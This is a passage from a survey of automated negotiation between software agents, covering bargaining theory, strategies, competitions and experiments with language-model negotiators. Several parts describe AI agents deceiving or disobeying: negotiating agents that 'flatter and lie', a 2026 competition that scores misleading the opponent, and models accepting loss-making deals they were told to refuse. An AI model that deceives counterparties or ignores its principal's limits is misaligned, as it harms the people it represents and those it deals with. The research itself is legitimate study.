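All of this depends on how the seller interprets an unexpected offer. The solution in the table assumes that the seller doesn't take one as a sign of a high limit without good reason. If sellers always inferred a high limit from an unexpected offer, many other outcomes would be equilibria. Northwestern University's *Lecture 7* (2023) similarly concludes that research on private information either gives no robust prediction or gives one that relies on the exact protocol and on extra assumptions of this kind.

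### Silence as a signal

Anat Admati and Motty Perry changed one rule so that an agent that refuses an offer can choose how long to wait before making a counteroffer, and it can't receive another offer during that time. If the seller is confident enough that the buyer's limit is 100, it opens at 81.05, and a buyer with that limit accepts. A buyer with a limit of 80 refuses, waits, and then offers 69.47, which the seller accepts.

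The silence must last long enough that a buyer with the higher limit wouldn't imitate it. That buyer gains 18.95 by accepting the opening price and would gain 30.53 by waiting for the later one, so the wait must reduce the deal's value by at least 38%. If the deal loses 10% of its value a day, this takes about four and a half days.

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) explains why a seller's willingness to wait is evidence of its limit in a way that its words aren't. A seller with a low limit expects to gain a lot from a sale and is reluctant to delay it, while one with a high limit has little to lose by waiting. In the paper, both sides' limits are private, and the talks begin with each side waiting for the other to make the first serious offer. The longer this lasts, the more pessimistic each side becomes about the other's limit.

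A long wait signals a low limit only if the buyer can't be reached during it. Once the buyer has committed to the wait, both sides know that its limit is low, and both would gain by agreeing on 69.47 immediately. But if they could do so, buyers with high limits would start the same wait, expecting the seller to interrupt it with an offer. Strict turns partly prevent this, because the seller can't make an offer during the buyer's turn. If the host allows only a few seconds per turn, the buyer can't send the signal at all.

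If each turn costs a fixed fee, delay doesn't reveal an agent's limit, because the fee is the same whatever the limit is. Perry studied this case with private limits on both sides and found that any trade takes place at the start. An alternative buyer can also weaken delay as a signal. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that a seller may end up worse off for being able to break off and sell elsewhere, because that option restricts how far a buyer with a low limit can use delay to signal it.

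### When the gain may be tiny

In these examples, the buyer's limit was certain to be at least 20 above the seller's. The seller therefore has a price at which it will certainly end the talks, and one can reason backward from there. If the buyer's limit is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, no such price exists, because some of the possible buyers still remaining always have limits just above 60.

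If only the seller makes offers and the buyer's willingness to accept a price doesn't depend on what happened earlier, the seller loses nearly all its power. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, at an interest rate of 10% a year, the seller opens by asking for 4.2% of the highest possible gain if it makes one offer a week and 1.63% if it makes one a day. For the laptop, the opening prices are 61.68 and 60.65.

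But the agents may also base their decisions on earlier offers. Suppose the seller opens near 80 and lowers its price very slowly, and both agents expect the price to collapse to just above 60 if the seller ever departs from this schedule. The seller then has a reason to keep to the schedule, and the buyer has no reason to wait for a better price. The seller earns nearly as much as if it could commit to 80 forever. About half of the possible buyers have to wait so long that their deals are worth almost nothing, which wastes about a quarter of the total surplus.

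Every outcome between these extremes is also possible. Alternating offers narrow the range only slightly. Almost any outcome compatible with the agents' incentives can be an equilibrium, as long as a buyer with a limit of 100 keeps at least half of its gain of 40. Ausubel and Deneckere think it would be wrong to exclude the history-dependent outcomes by assumption. To predict the outcome, a designer who knows both agents' preferences exactly would still need to know what the agents expect of each other.

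### Private deadlines

Software agents often have a deadline instead of a discount factor. In *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, Hurkens and Vulkan (2006) point out that people find it easier to say when they need something than how much they would pay to get it a day sooner.

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, studied agents that each have a firm deadline the other doesn't know. They found only one equilibrium outcome, in which both agents wait until the earlier deadline and the agent whose time has run out then concedes everything. If the laptop's seller must finish by four o'clock and the buyer by five, both wait until four, when the seller sells for 60.

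Neither agent offers a compromise, because making or accepting one suggests that an agent is short of time. If the seller offered 80 at three o'clock, the buyer would suspect that the seller's deadline was close and would wait for a lower price. If the buyer accepted, the seller would realise that it could probably have outlasted the buyer. In most cases the agents' impatience and attitudes to risk don't change the result, because the deadline overrides both.

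Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, reached a much milder conclusion by changing what the agents know and control. Both agents know the deadline, and each can choose when to send an offer. Every offer arrives, but only after a random delay, so it may miss the deadline. If the delay is equally likely to be anything up to one second, an offer sent 0.4 seconds before the deadline has a 40% chance of arriving in time.

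In equilibrium, the agents wait at first, then make and reject offers. Any agreement comes near the deadline, which they sometimes miss. On average they split the surplus almost equally, because random message delays mean that neither agent can count on making the last offer. If messages were instant and turns strict, the agent with the last offer could take nearly everything.

| Model | Deadline | When agents may offer | Prediction |
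|---|---|---|---|
| Ståhl's finite game | One, which both know | In strict turns | Immediate deal; the last offer can carry great power |
| Sandholm and Vulkan | One each, known only to its owner | At any time, in any order | Nothing until the first deadline, then total concession |
| Ma and Manove | One, which both know | When they choose, with random delays in delivery | Late deal close to an even split, or none |

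Sandholm and Vulkan's result also requires both agents to know the size of the surplus and the probability of each possible deadline. Their agents can stay silent for as long as they like, which strict turns don't allow. An agent in alternating offers could presumably get the same effect by repeating a demand the other agent is sure to reject. But if the surplus is also uncertain, silence or a repeated demand may mean that no deal is possible, and the other agent, if it can leave, may do so before either deadline.

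A private deadline affects bargaining very differently from one that is simply unpredictable. According to Hurkens and Vulkan, Muhamet Yildiz found that agents often agree near a fixed deadline but agree immediately if the deadline is random. The risk that a visitor's phone will lose its connection at any moment is therefore a reason to settle, while a departure time that only the visitor knows is a reason to wait.

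Deadlines can cause delay even when nothing is private. Hurkens and Vulkan modelled a market that pairs traders at random in each period, with each trader knowing its partner's deadline. Two traders with plenty of time may refuse to deal with each other because each hopes to meet a trader closer to its deadline. Pairing traders with equal deadlines removes this delay, and the pairing service doesn't need to interfere in the bargaining. Hurkens and Vulkan (2015) extended the analysis to traders who don't know their partners' deadlines.

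### What an agent can compute

An agent's designer can realistically leave all this to an algorithm when both agents know everything and there is a deadline. Working backward through 20 rounds of bargaining over a single price takes only 40 simple steps. Francesco Di Giunta and Nicola Gatti showed that the calculation is also manageable for deals with many issues if the agents can divide each issue finely and the value of a deal is a weighted sum.

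Private information breaks this procedure. The seller's best action on the last turn now depends on its beliefs about the buyer at that point. Those beliefs depend on the offers it has seen, which the buyer chose anticipating the seller's reaction. The program has to find strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other at every turn, including turns that the agents should never reach. Bo An, Gatti and Victor Lesser developed a method for alternating offers in which one agent's reservation price is uncertain. It combines backward reasoning with a search over the ways that agent's possible types might behave alike or differently.

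*Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, simplifies the problem by having each agent consider only two possible deadlines and two possible reservation prices for its opponent, with a probability for each. The agent also assumes that its opponent concedes according to the time left. It then compares a few schedules of offers and picks the one with the highest expected value.

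Suppose the seller must finish by either four or five o'clock, and the buyer has until six and prefers a later deal. The buyer can raise its offers to the seller's lowest acceptable price by four and then hold, or reach that price only at five. The first schedule works with either deadline, while the second secures a later deal but fails if the seller leaves at four. In one of the researchers' experiments, the second schedule was better when the chance of the early deadline was below about 30%. This threshold rose as the two possible deadlines moved further apart.

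As in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, the agent with the longer deadline gets the whole surplus, but here the cost or benefit of delay still affects the agents' payoffs. The method is quick and easy to program, but the chosen schedule is the best only against an opponent that behaves as assumed. An opponent could exploit it by making offers that give a false impression of its deadline.

Bargaining over several issues adds a further difficulty, because the procedure can affect the outcome. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, compares three procedures: bargaining over all issues as a package, over each separately but at the same time, or over one after another. In the laptop example, agents that discuss price and delivery together can trade a higher price for faster delivery. If they settle delivery separately, they can't make that trade, and the seller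 has no reason to offer the faster option.

Packages are harder to compute, however. If the issues are all-or-nothing, an agent has to find the package that is best for itself among those the opponent would accept. With 30 such issues, there are about a billion packages. Finding the best one is a form of the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case of that problem exactly in reasonable time. Good approximations exist, but an approximate offer may fall just short of what the opponent would accept, which also changes the opponent's best reply.

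Computing may use up the time before the deadline. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) describes two agents that bargain over whether to carry out a joint plan while they are still working out how good it is. Each has to decide how to divide its time between improving its own plan and the joint one, which affects what it can sensibly offer. Agents for two companies might face this problem when negotiating to share a delivery van, since the savings depend on a route that neither has finished planning.

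## Simulations and tournaments with programmed agents

Game theory gives two agents little practical guidance when their limits are private and the deal has many linked parts. Computer scientists have mostly programmed agents with rules of thumb instead, let them bargain thousands of times in a simulator, and compared the deals. These simulations show how well particular strategies do under the alternating-offers protocol, and one study also compares direct bargaining with mediated bargaining on the same problem.

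### Why simulation took over

Most game-theoretic models assume that both agents are rational, know every possible deal, and know the other's attitude to risk and how much each deal is worth to the other. In *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents*, Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais (2009) argue that these assumptions fail in most realistic settings because software has limited capacity to compute and communicate.

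The number of possible deals is the most obvious obstacle. Ten issues with ten values each allow 10¹⁰ deals. A program that scores a million deals a second would need almost three hours to work out what each is worth to its owner, before considering the opponent.

If the issues were independent, even a large number of possible deals would be manageable. The agent could find its best deal by choosing the best value for each issue separately, checking only 100 scores. This shortcut fails when issues are linked, and an agent that improves its deal one change at a time can get stuck, as Klein and colleagues' hill-climbers did.

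Rules of thumb require far less computing, but Lopes and colleagues note that they are usually ad hoc, that they often lead to suboptimal deals, and that nobody understands precisely why they behave as they do. Without a theory to predict how a strategy will perform, researchers have to test it extensively.

### The parts of a strategy

Strategies in this field usually combine a rule for making offers, a model of the opponent and a rule for accepting. The rule for making offers starts with a concession curve, which sets the lowest utility the agent will ask for at each moment. Let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the agent's deadline, and let r be the agent's reservation value on a scale from 0 to 1. A common form is:

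U(t) = 1 − (1 − r)t^(1/e)

The parameter e controls when the agent concedes. If e is below 1, the agent makes most of its concessions near the deadline. Researchers call this strategy "boulware", after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers. If e is above 1, the agent concedes early and is called a "conceder". If e is exactly 1, it concedes at a steady rate.

The table applies the formula to a laptop seller that opens at 110 and has a limit of 60.

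| Share of time used | Stubborn seller (e = 0.2) | Steady seller (e = 1) | Yielding seller (e = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110.00 | 110.00 | 110.00 |
| 25% | 109.95 | 97.50 | 72.11 |
| 50% | 108.44 | 85.00 | 66.47 |
| 75% | 98.13 | 72.50 | 62.80 |
| 100% | 60.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 |

If the buyer starts at 50 and rises steadily to its limit of 100 by the same deadline, the stubborn seller gets about 91, the steady one 80 and the yielding one about 69. Being stubborn therefore gets an agent a better price against a steady opponent. But if the buyer is equally stubborn, the price is 80 again, and the agents reach it after 90% of the time, compared with 60% for two steady agents. That leaves them little time if a message goes missing.

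The curve sets how much an agent asks for, but many different deals may meet that target. The agent can then choose the deal most similar to the opponent's last offer, as Lai and colleagues' agents do. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues measure similarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each issue. This requires no knowledge of the opponent, but it assumes that neighbouring numbers stand for similar things. That is reasonable for prices, but it works for chair models only if someone has given similar chairs neighbouring numbers.

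An agent can also build an explicit model of its opponent. A frequency model counts how often the opponent asks for each value. If a buyer asks for fast delivery in nine offers out of ten while the price it offers keeps changing, fast delivery probably matters to it. Renting and colleagues use a frequency model and cite an analysis that found it performs almost as well as perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes other models that estimate which offers an opponent would accept, when its deadline is, or how it will bid next. Predicting bids is hard because the opponent may change its strategy during the negotiation.

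An agent usually decides whether to accept by comparing the incoming offer with its own next offer. If the seller is about to ask 84 and the buyer offers 85, the seller should accept, since its own proposal would get it less. Renting and colleagues add a rule that lets an agent accept an offer below its target near the end of the session if that offer compares well with others the agent has recently received.

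### A furniture deal, round by round

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues illustrate their strategy with a buyer and a seller of chairs and tables. A deal consists of a price level, a chair model and a table model, each numbered from 0 to 9. The buyer cares which chair goes with which table, and neither agent knows the other's preferences. Each agent may send up to two offers per turn and lowers its target by about 0.1 per round.

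In the table, 1-2-5 means price level 1, chair 2 and table 5. The number in brackets is the offer's value to the agent receiving it.

| Round | Target range | Buyer's offers | Seller's offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95–1.00 | 1-1-6 (0.35), 0-1-6 (0.25) | 8-1-1 (0.18), 9-1-1 (0.18) |
| 2 | 0.85–0.95 | 1-2-5 (0.25), 0-1-5 (0.15) | 6-1-1 (0.34), 9-4-1 (0.18) |
| 3 | 0.75–0.85 | 1-1-1 (0.69), 1-1-0 (0.53) | 4-1-1 (0.50) |
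| 4 | 0.65–0.75 | 1-1-7 (0.33) | 1-1-1 (0.81), 1-2-1 (0.81) |

The buyer makes the breakthrough in round 2 by combining the seller's offer, 8-1-1, with its own offer, 1-2-5. It keeps its own low price and takes the seller's values for the chair and table, which gives 1-1-1. This is worth 0.81 to the buyer, too little for round 2, so the buyer stores it and sends it in round 3.

The seller refuses 1-1-1, which is worth 0.69 to it, because its own next offer, due in the same round, must be worth at least 0.75 to it. One round later this target has fallen, and the seller proposes both 1-1-1 and 1-2-1. The buyer accepts 1-2-1, which is worth 0.81 to the buyer and 0.69 to the seller. This deal is the Nash solution, and the agents reach it without disclosing their preferences to each other.

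### Finding good deals with few samples

The furniture example has only 1,000 possible deals. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues designed a two-stage method for problems too large to search completely.

Before negotiating, each agent samples its own preferences with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The agent starts with a set of deals, combines pairs of them, and makes random changes. Each new deal competes only with the parent it most resembles, so the search keeps a variety of good deals rather than converging on one.

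During the talks, each time the agent receives an offer, it finds the most similar deals in its collection that meet its current target. It combines the offer with these deals as the furniture buyer did, choosing at random which issues to take from each, and makes further random changes to the results. It keeps even the deals that are worth too little to it now, because its target will fall.

The researchers compared this method with two others:

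- Lai and colleagues' method, with access to every possible deal. To find all the deals that meet its target, it may have to evaluate the agent's whole preference function.
- A version that samples only before the talks. It examined as many deals in total as the new method, but didn't use the opponent's offers to create more.

The test problems had four to seven issues with ten values each. Each agent's preferences were a random set of bonuses for particular combinations of values. The researchers generated 100 problems of each size and ran each one 30 times. Each agent conceded steadily, had a ten-round deadline unknown to the other, and preferred any deal to none.

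With six issues and three offers per turn, the new method examined an average of 1,510 deals out of a million. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the method with access to all million deals in distance from the Nash solution, distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, or number of rounds. The version that sampled only beforehand did worse, and the gap widened as the number of issues grew. It needed 5,506 samples to do as well, about 3.6 times as many as the new method.

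The experiment gives good evidence that an agent can use its opponent's offers to guide its search, but much weaker evidence about how the agent would bargain with a difficult opponent, because the agents had equal deadlines and conceded at the same rate. It had no mediated version, so it can't show whether a mediator would have found better deals.

The researchers also varied k, the maximum number of offers per turn, on problems with six issues. All three methods found better deals as k rose from 1 to 7. Lai and colleagues had earlier found that larger bundles helped.

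The effect on communication is less clear. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues report how many deals each agent examined. An agent examined 256 deals beforehand and 104 × k in each round, so readers can calculate the average number of rounds.

| Offers per turn (k) | Deals examined | Average rounds | Offers sent by both agents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 773 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,653 | 4.5 | 27 |
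| 5 | 2,497 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 7 | 3,357 | 4.3 | 60 |

If a bundle counts as one message, raising k from 1 to 7 cuts the number of messages by about a seventh, though the agents send up to six times as many offers. Larger bundles produce better deals and slightly shorter talks, but they probably don't save bandwidth, which was one of the arguments for them.

Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, tried a different way to reduce the number of messages. When making an offer, their agents could also state that they would never accept a certain value of one issue, such as slow delivery. If the two agents together rule out every value of an issue, no deal is possible and they can stop.

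The researchers ran just over a million simulated negotiations with five issues of five values each. These statements saved 75 messages on average, but the median saving was only 8, so a minority of long negotiations accounts for most of the benefit. For agents that worked down a list of their favourite deals, the result was equally good in 82% of cases, better in 15% and worse in 3%. However, the agents always told the truth, whereas a real seller might try to get a higher price by falsely saying that it would never go below 90.

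### With and without a mediator

*Comparing Mediated and Unmediated Agent-Based Negotiation in Wi-Fi Channel Assignment* (Romero, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether agents can do without a mediator. The test simulated a block of 40 flats, each with its own Wi-Fi access point. Each access point must use one of 11 channels, which gives 11⁴⁰ (about 4.5 × 10⁴¹) possible assignments. Neighbours on the same or overlapping channels interfere with each other. Each agent controls some of the access points and tries to get the fastest connections for the devices attached to them.

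The mediated version follows Klein and colleagues' basic design. The mediator changes one channel at a time, and the agents vote like annealers.

In the version with alternating offers, each of two agents first runs a similar search alone and stores every assignment it tries, with an estimate of the assignment's value to each side. The agents then take turns making offers, up to 50 in total. Each agent steadily lowers its target and, from the stored assignments that meet it, offers the one it estimates is worth the most to the other agent.

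The researchers also tested four agents with and without a mediator. Without one, all four agents put proposals into a common pool in each round and then voted on them, instead of alternating offers.

| Version | Total speed, 2 devices per access point | Total speed, 4 devices | Fairness, 2 devices | Fairness, 4 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, mediator | 1,670 | 2,527 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
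| Two agents, alternating offers | 1,655 | 2,525 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Four agents, mediator | 1,755 | 2,656 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| Four agents, pooled proposals | 1,646 | 2,421 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

The fairness index is 1 when all agents do equally well. The researchers also tested six devices per access point, but the published figures for four and six devices are identical to the last digit, which is probably a mistake.

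With two agents, alternating offers did as well as the mediated approach. With four agents, total speed was 6% lower without a mediator for two devices and 9% lower for four devices, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The product of the agents' utilities was 23% and 31% lower, respectively. Romero and colleagues conclude that the two approaches perform similarly in general, but the four-agent results don't support this.

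The result for two agents is an important counterexample to the claim that complex deals almost always need a mediator. But Wi-Fi makes it unusually easy to guess what the other side wants, because every agent wants less interference, which depends on where the devices are. The agents had a map of all the devices, with random errors of about two metres in the positions of the other side's devices, whereas a furniture buyer has no comparable information about a seller's preferences.

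The reported communication load is 3,000 with a mediator and 50 without one. The first figure is the number of proposals the mediator made, and it leaves out the agents' votes on each proposal. The second is the number of rounds allowed without a mediator, but with four agents, each round contains four proposals as well as votes. For two agents, direct bargaining clearly needs far fewer messages, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search, because each agent runs 3,000 search steps on its own computer.

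Romero and colleagues argue that direct bargaining also protects privacy, because the agents no longer vote on thousands of proposals. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much anyone could learn from the votes or the offers. They also leave open whether an agent could gain by departing from its assigned strategy. All the agents conceded at the same steady rate, so an agent that conceded more slowly might have done better at its neighbour's expense.

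### What the competition has shown

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) pits programs from different teams against each other. The first edition, in 2010, had 7 participants. The 2025 edition had 142 researchers in 42 teams, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The teams publish their code, so later researchers can test new agents against past winners.

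Simple methods have done surprisingly well. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most entries, including the winners, follow fixed rules, and describes the competition's tasks as relatively simple. The 2014 problems were large, however, with 10 to 50 linked issues and ten values for each. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) uses the smallest version, which has 10¹⁰ possible deals, as a test.

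The differences between top agents can be tiny. Renting and colleagues held a tournament between past entrants, and the winner beat the runner-up by only 0.012%. They then added an agent with automatically tuned settings, which beat the next-best agent by 5.1% against opponents and on problems not used in tuning.

Each negotiation could last a minute, so testing one group of settings against all 20 training opponents on all 56 training problems would have taken over 18 hours. The tuning program therefore tried each group on a few cases and dropped the bad groups early. Renting and colleagues conclude that no single strategy is best, and that designers should look for a good strategy for the opponents and problems they expect.

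### MiCRO, a strategy with almost no parts

Dave de Jonge introduced a strategy called MiCRO in 2022 to find out how demanding the competition's problems really were. It doesn't model the opponent, learn from the talks or use a concession curve. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* describes how it works:

1. Before the talks, the agent sorts all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
2. On its turn, it counts how many different offers each side has made. If the opponent has made at least as many as it has, the agent offers the next deal on its list.
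3. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose, and never accepts or proposes anything below its reservation value.

The agent makes the smallest possible concession, and only in return for a new offer. It only has to rank the deals, not measure how much better one is than another.

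MiCRO outperformed top agents from several past competitions in de Jonge's two-agent tests. It came ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. In a later equilibrium analysis, it was the best of the 2022 entries. If both sides used MiCRO, neither could gain by switching to another entry, and this was the best such equilibrium. Ranking by average score probably favored agents that were good at exploiting weak opponents.

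In a three-agent version, MiCRO averaged 81.4 points out of 100 against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, which scored 75.8, 79.6 and 80.5. Its lead over the best of them may be due to chance.

De Jonge concluded that the usual problems may be too simple to reward sophisticated agents. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that a complex agent is good because it did well on them. But it doesn't show that modelling the opponent is useless. MiCRO needs a sorted list of every deal. A list of 10¹⁰ deals would take up tens of gigabytes, and no computer could store the list for the Wi-Fi problem.

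MiCRO can also fail on a very small problem. Suppose the laptop's seller and buyer both use it and the host allows whole-dollar prices from 40 to 120. The seller comes down from 120 and the buyer goes up from 40, a dollar at a time, and they agree on 80. If the host instead allows prices from 60 to 150, the buyer reaches its limit of 100 while the seller is still above that. The buyer makes no more new offers, so the seller stops at 109. They repeat old offers until the deadline and lose a surplus of 40. MiCRO matches the other side's number of concessions, which is fair only if the two sides have about equally far to go. De Jonge presents it as a benchmark for other strategies and doesn't recommend it for practical use.

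### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025, the main league made the problems harder by linking several negotiations. A "center" agent bargained with a series of "edge" agents, one at a time under the alternating-offers protocol, and its score depended on the combination of deals. For example, a buyer that wants exactly ten items from several sellers has to decide how many to buy from the first before it knows what the others will offer.

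*Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025) shows how quickly the number of possible combinations of deals grows. An agent with three opponents and 100 possible deals with each faces a million combinations, while one with five opponents and 1,000 possible deals with each faces 10¹⁵. For many teams, the biggest problem was running out of memory.

| Agent | Score as center | Score as edge | Final score |
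|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

RUFL and SAC Agent shared first place. RUFL estimates the value of each deal by looking a limited number of negotiations ahead. When it is the center agent, it rejects every offer until the end and proposes deals that suit it. Meanwhile, it fits a concession curve to the opponent's offers and uses the curve to choose its final proposal. Agents lose nothing by waiting in this league, and most opponents concede as the deadline approaches. RUFL would be a poor choice for a market where other buyers might take the item first.

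SAC Agent uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to set how fast it concedes. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, both SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent chose each deal as though it were the last. This avoids the memory problem. The organisers think it limits performance, but two of the top three agents did it.

The ranking changed a lot between stages. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists UFunAtAgent as 11th among the 12 finalists in the qualifying round and third in the final. Each finalist played more than 140,000 negotiations in each of two runs of the final, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. An agent's rank probably depended heavily on which opponents it faced.

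In the 2025 supply-chain league, agents ran factories and bargained with several suppliers and customers at once. CostAverseAgent, Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent shared first place in the simpler track with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896, slightly below the 1.0915 scored by the previous year's winner, which also ran. In the harder track, AS0 won with 1.009, ahead of the 2024 winner's 0.992. Aydoğan and colleagues report that for the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied more on task-specific rules than on complex opponent models. AS0, for example, sets a minimum price that covers its production and storage costs. Progress also slowed in 2025. In every earlier year since 2020, all the finalists had been able to beat the previous year's winner.

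In 2026, the main league returned to single negotiations between two agents, with deception as its theme. Under the ANL rules, each agent scored points for its deal, and the two split an extra point according to how well each had misled the other's opponent model. This scoring tests a weakness of frequency models in particular. A buyer that doesn't care about delivery can keep asking for the fast option and later "concede" it in return for a lower price.

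The organisers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The season's frozen leaderboard, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), covers 25,600 negotiations on eight problems. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The organisers' default agent had 1,245. The leaderboard doesn't give the final standings, and Snake, for example, was not on the list of agents due to run in the official competition.

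### The simulator as a hidden host

In simulations, the researcher usually gives each agent a formula for exactly what every deal is worth to its owner. A real owner may not know how much faster delivery is worth, and may change their mind when they see an offer. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues list the difficulty of finding out what people want among the main barriers to using such agents in practice. The formulas can also affect which strategy wins. For example, if the experimenter draws bonuses at random, the two sides' interests may conflict more or less than they would in any real market.

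The opponents matter at least as much. Sánchez-Anguix's and Romero's agents faced opponents that used the same method. Tournament opponents are more varied, but they come from teams trying to win under the same published rules. An agent on an open network might meet a program that never concedes, lies about its deadline, or was designed to exploit it.

Even in studies of agents that bargain without a third party, the simulator hosts the negotiation. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues argue for direct bargaining partly because agents come and go so freely, but no agent leaves partway through their experiments. When a simulator enforces strict turns and has a working clock, agents also avoid the problem Festen raised of how to interpret a partner's silence.

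The simulator's rules also affect the results. When Vente and colleagues measured how many messages their agents saved, the simulator limited each negotiation to 400 single offers. Without this limit, two agents that could never agree might have continued much longer, and the average saving would then have been larger. RUFL's strategy of waiting until the last moment depends on a deadline that the host announces and enforces to the exact turn.

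Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues also tested their agent on real devices, running 30 negotiations over five issues between a phone and a desktop computer. The negotiations took 0.77 seconds on average, after 0.26 seconds of preparation, and the agent spent more than half of that time sending offers and waiting for replies. An agent on a modest phone can therefore bargain quickly enough for a trade fair. The test measured only speed, so it is still unknown how well the strategy works when a visitor walks out of range in the middle of a round.

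## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

The programmed agents in those simulations exchanged little besides offers. An agent built on a language model, a program that generates text, can also argue, ask questions, flatter and lie. Its designer writes a prompt that explains in ordinary language the agent's role, its limit and how the talks work, and doesn't have to write a concession curve or a rule for accepting. This makes the agent much easier to set up, but it may be unclear when the agent has made an offer, and the agent may accept a deal it was instructed to refuse.

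### When a price counts as an offer

If the laptop's buyer writes, "Others are selling these for 75, so 80 would be a stretch," and the seller replies, "80 works for me," it is unclear whether the buyer offered 80 or was only explaining why 80 is too much. Two people would clear this up, but a host has to record either a deal or no deal.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide two goods in free conversation, and a program searched each conversation for an acceptance. An early version found deals in only 70% of negotiations. After they corrected it, the program recorded three failures in a new set of 30 negotiations. They read all three and found that two were really agreements. In one of these, an agent had named the "agreed-upon allocation" without using the word ACCEPT. In the remaining case, an agent had proposed a new split and accepted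 it in the same message.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving agents a separate command for each kind of move.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Make an offer | Proposes a price that the other agent can accept |
| Respond to an offer | Accepts or rejects the other agent's price |
| Send a message | Delivers text that commits nobody |
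| Quit | Ends the talks without a deal |

A price in a message has no effect until the agent puts it in an offer, so the researchers can calculate each side's gain and concessions without interpreting any text. Each turn allows up to three commands, so an agent can reject an offer, explain why and make a counteroffer in the same turn.

The separate rejection differs slightly from the state machine described earlier, and presumably lets an agent leave right after the other refuses its offer. The commands don't prove that an agent has its owner's authority to make an offer, and they don't stop the text from influencing the other agent.

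### A wholesale deal with a known solution

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes goods for 30 each, and the buyer resells them for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Average demand is either 80 units or 40, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Since the cost is half the retail price, the best quantity equals average demand. If demand follows a bell curve, the best contract is worth about 2,160 to the two sides together when average demand is 80, and about 960 when it is 40.

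A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then accept a smaller payment. But to keep up the pretence, the buyer would have to order fewer units than it could sell.

The benchmark comes partly from a 2015 analysis by Feng and colleagues, who looked for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the offers it has seen. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 offers on average. Feng and colleagues solved only the version in which the seller opens, so Liang and Xu derived the version in which the buyer opens.

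The language-model agents take turns making offers, sending a message with each one, and the talks end after at most ten offers, which Liang and Xu call rounds. The agents have no exit command, but leaving would gain them nothing because both get zero without a deal. The prompts include the profit formulas and an instruction to refuse any contract that loses money.

The main results come from 2,160 of the negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu grouped the nine models into three capability tiers.

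| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | All nine | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Surplus realised, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| Average number of offers | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus left after the cost of delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.5% | None |

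The agents missed only 4.6% of the possible surplus, not counting losses from delay. Poorly chosen quantities account for 2.9 percentage points of this, failed negotiations for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6.

Delay did far more damage, destroying between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors in the prompts. These factors ranged from 0.9 down to 0.4 per offer. That is very steep discounting for software that answers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figures as a stress test. Such discounting would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer. When the researchers removed discounting from the prompts, the average number of offers rose from 3.39 to 4.02, so the agents do hurry when delay shrinks the surplus, but not nearly enough.

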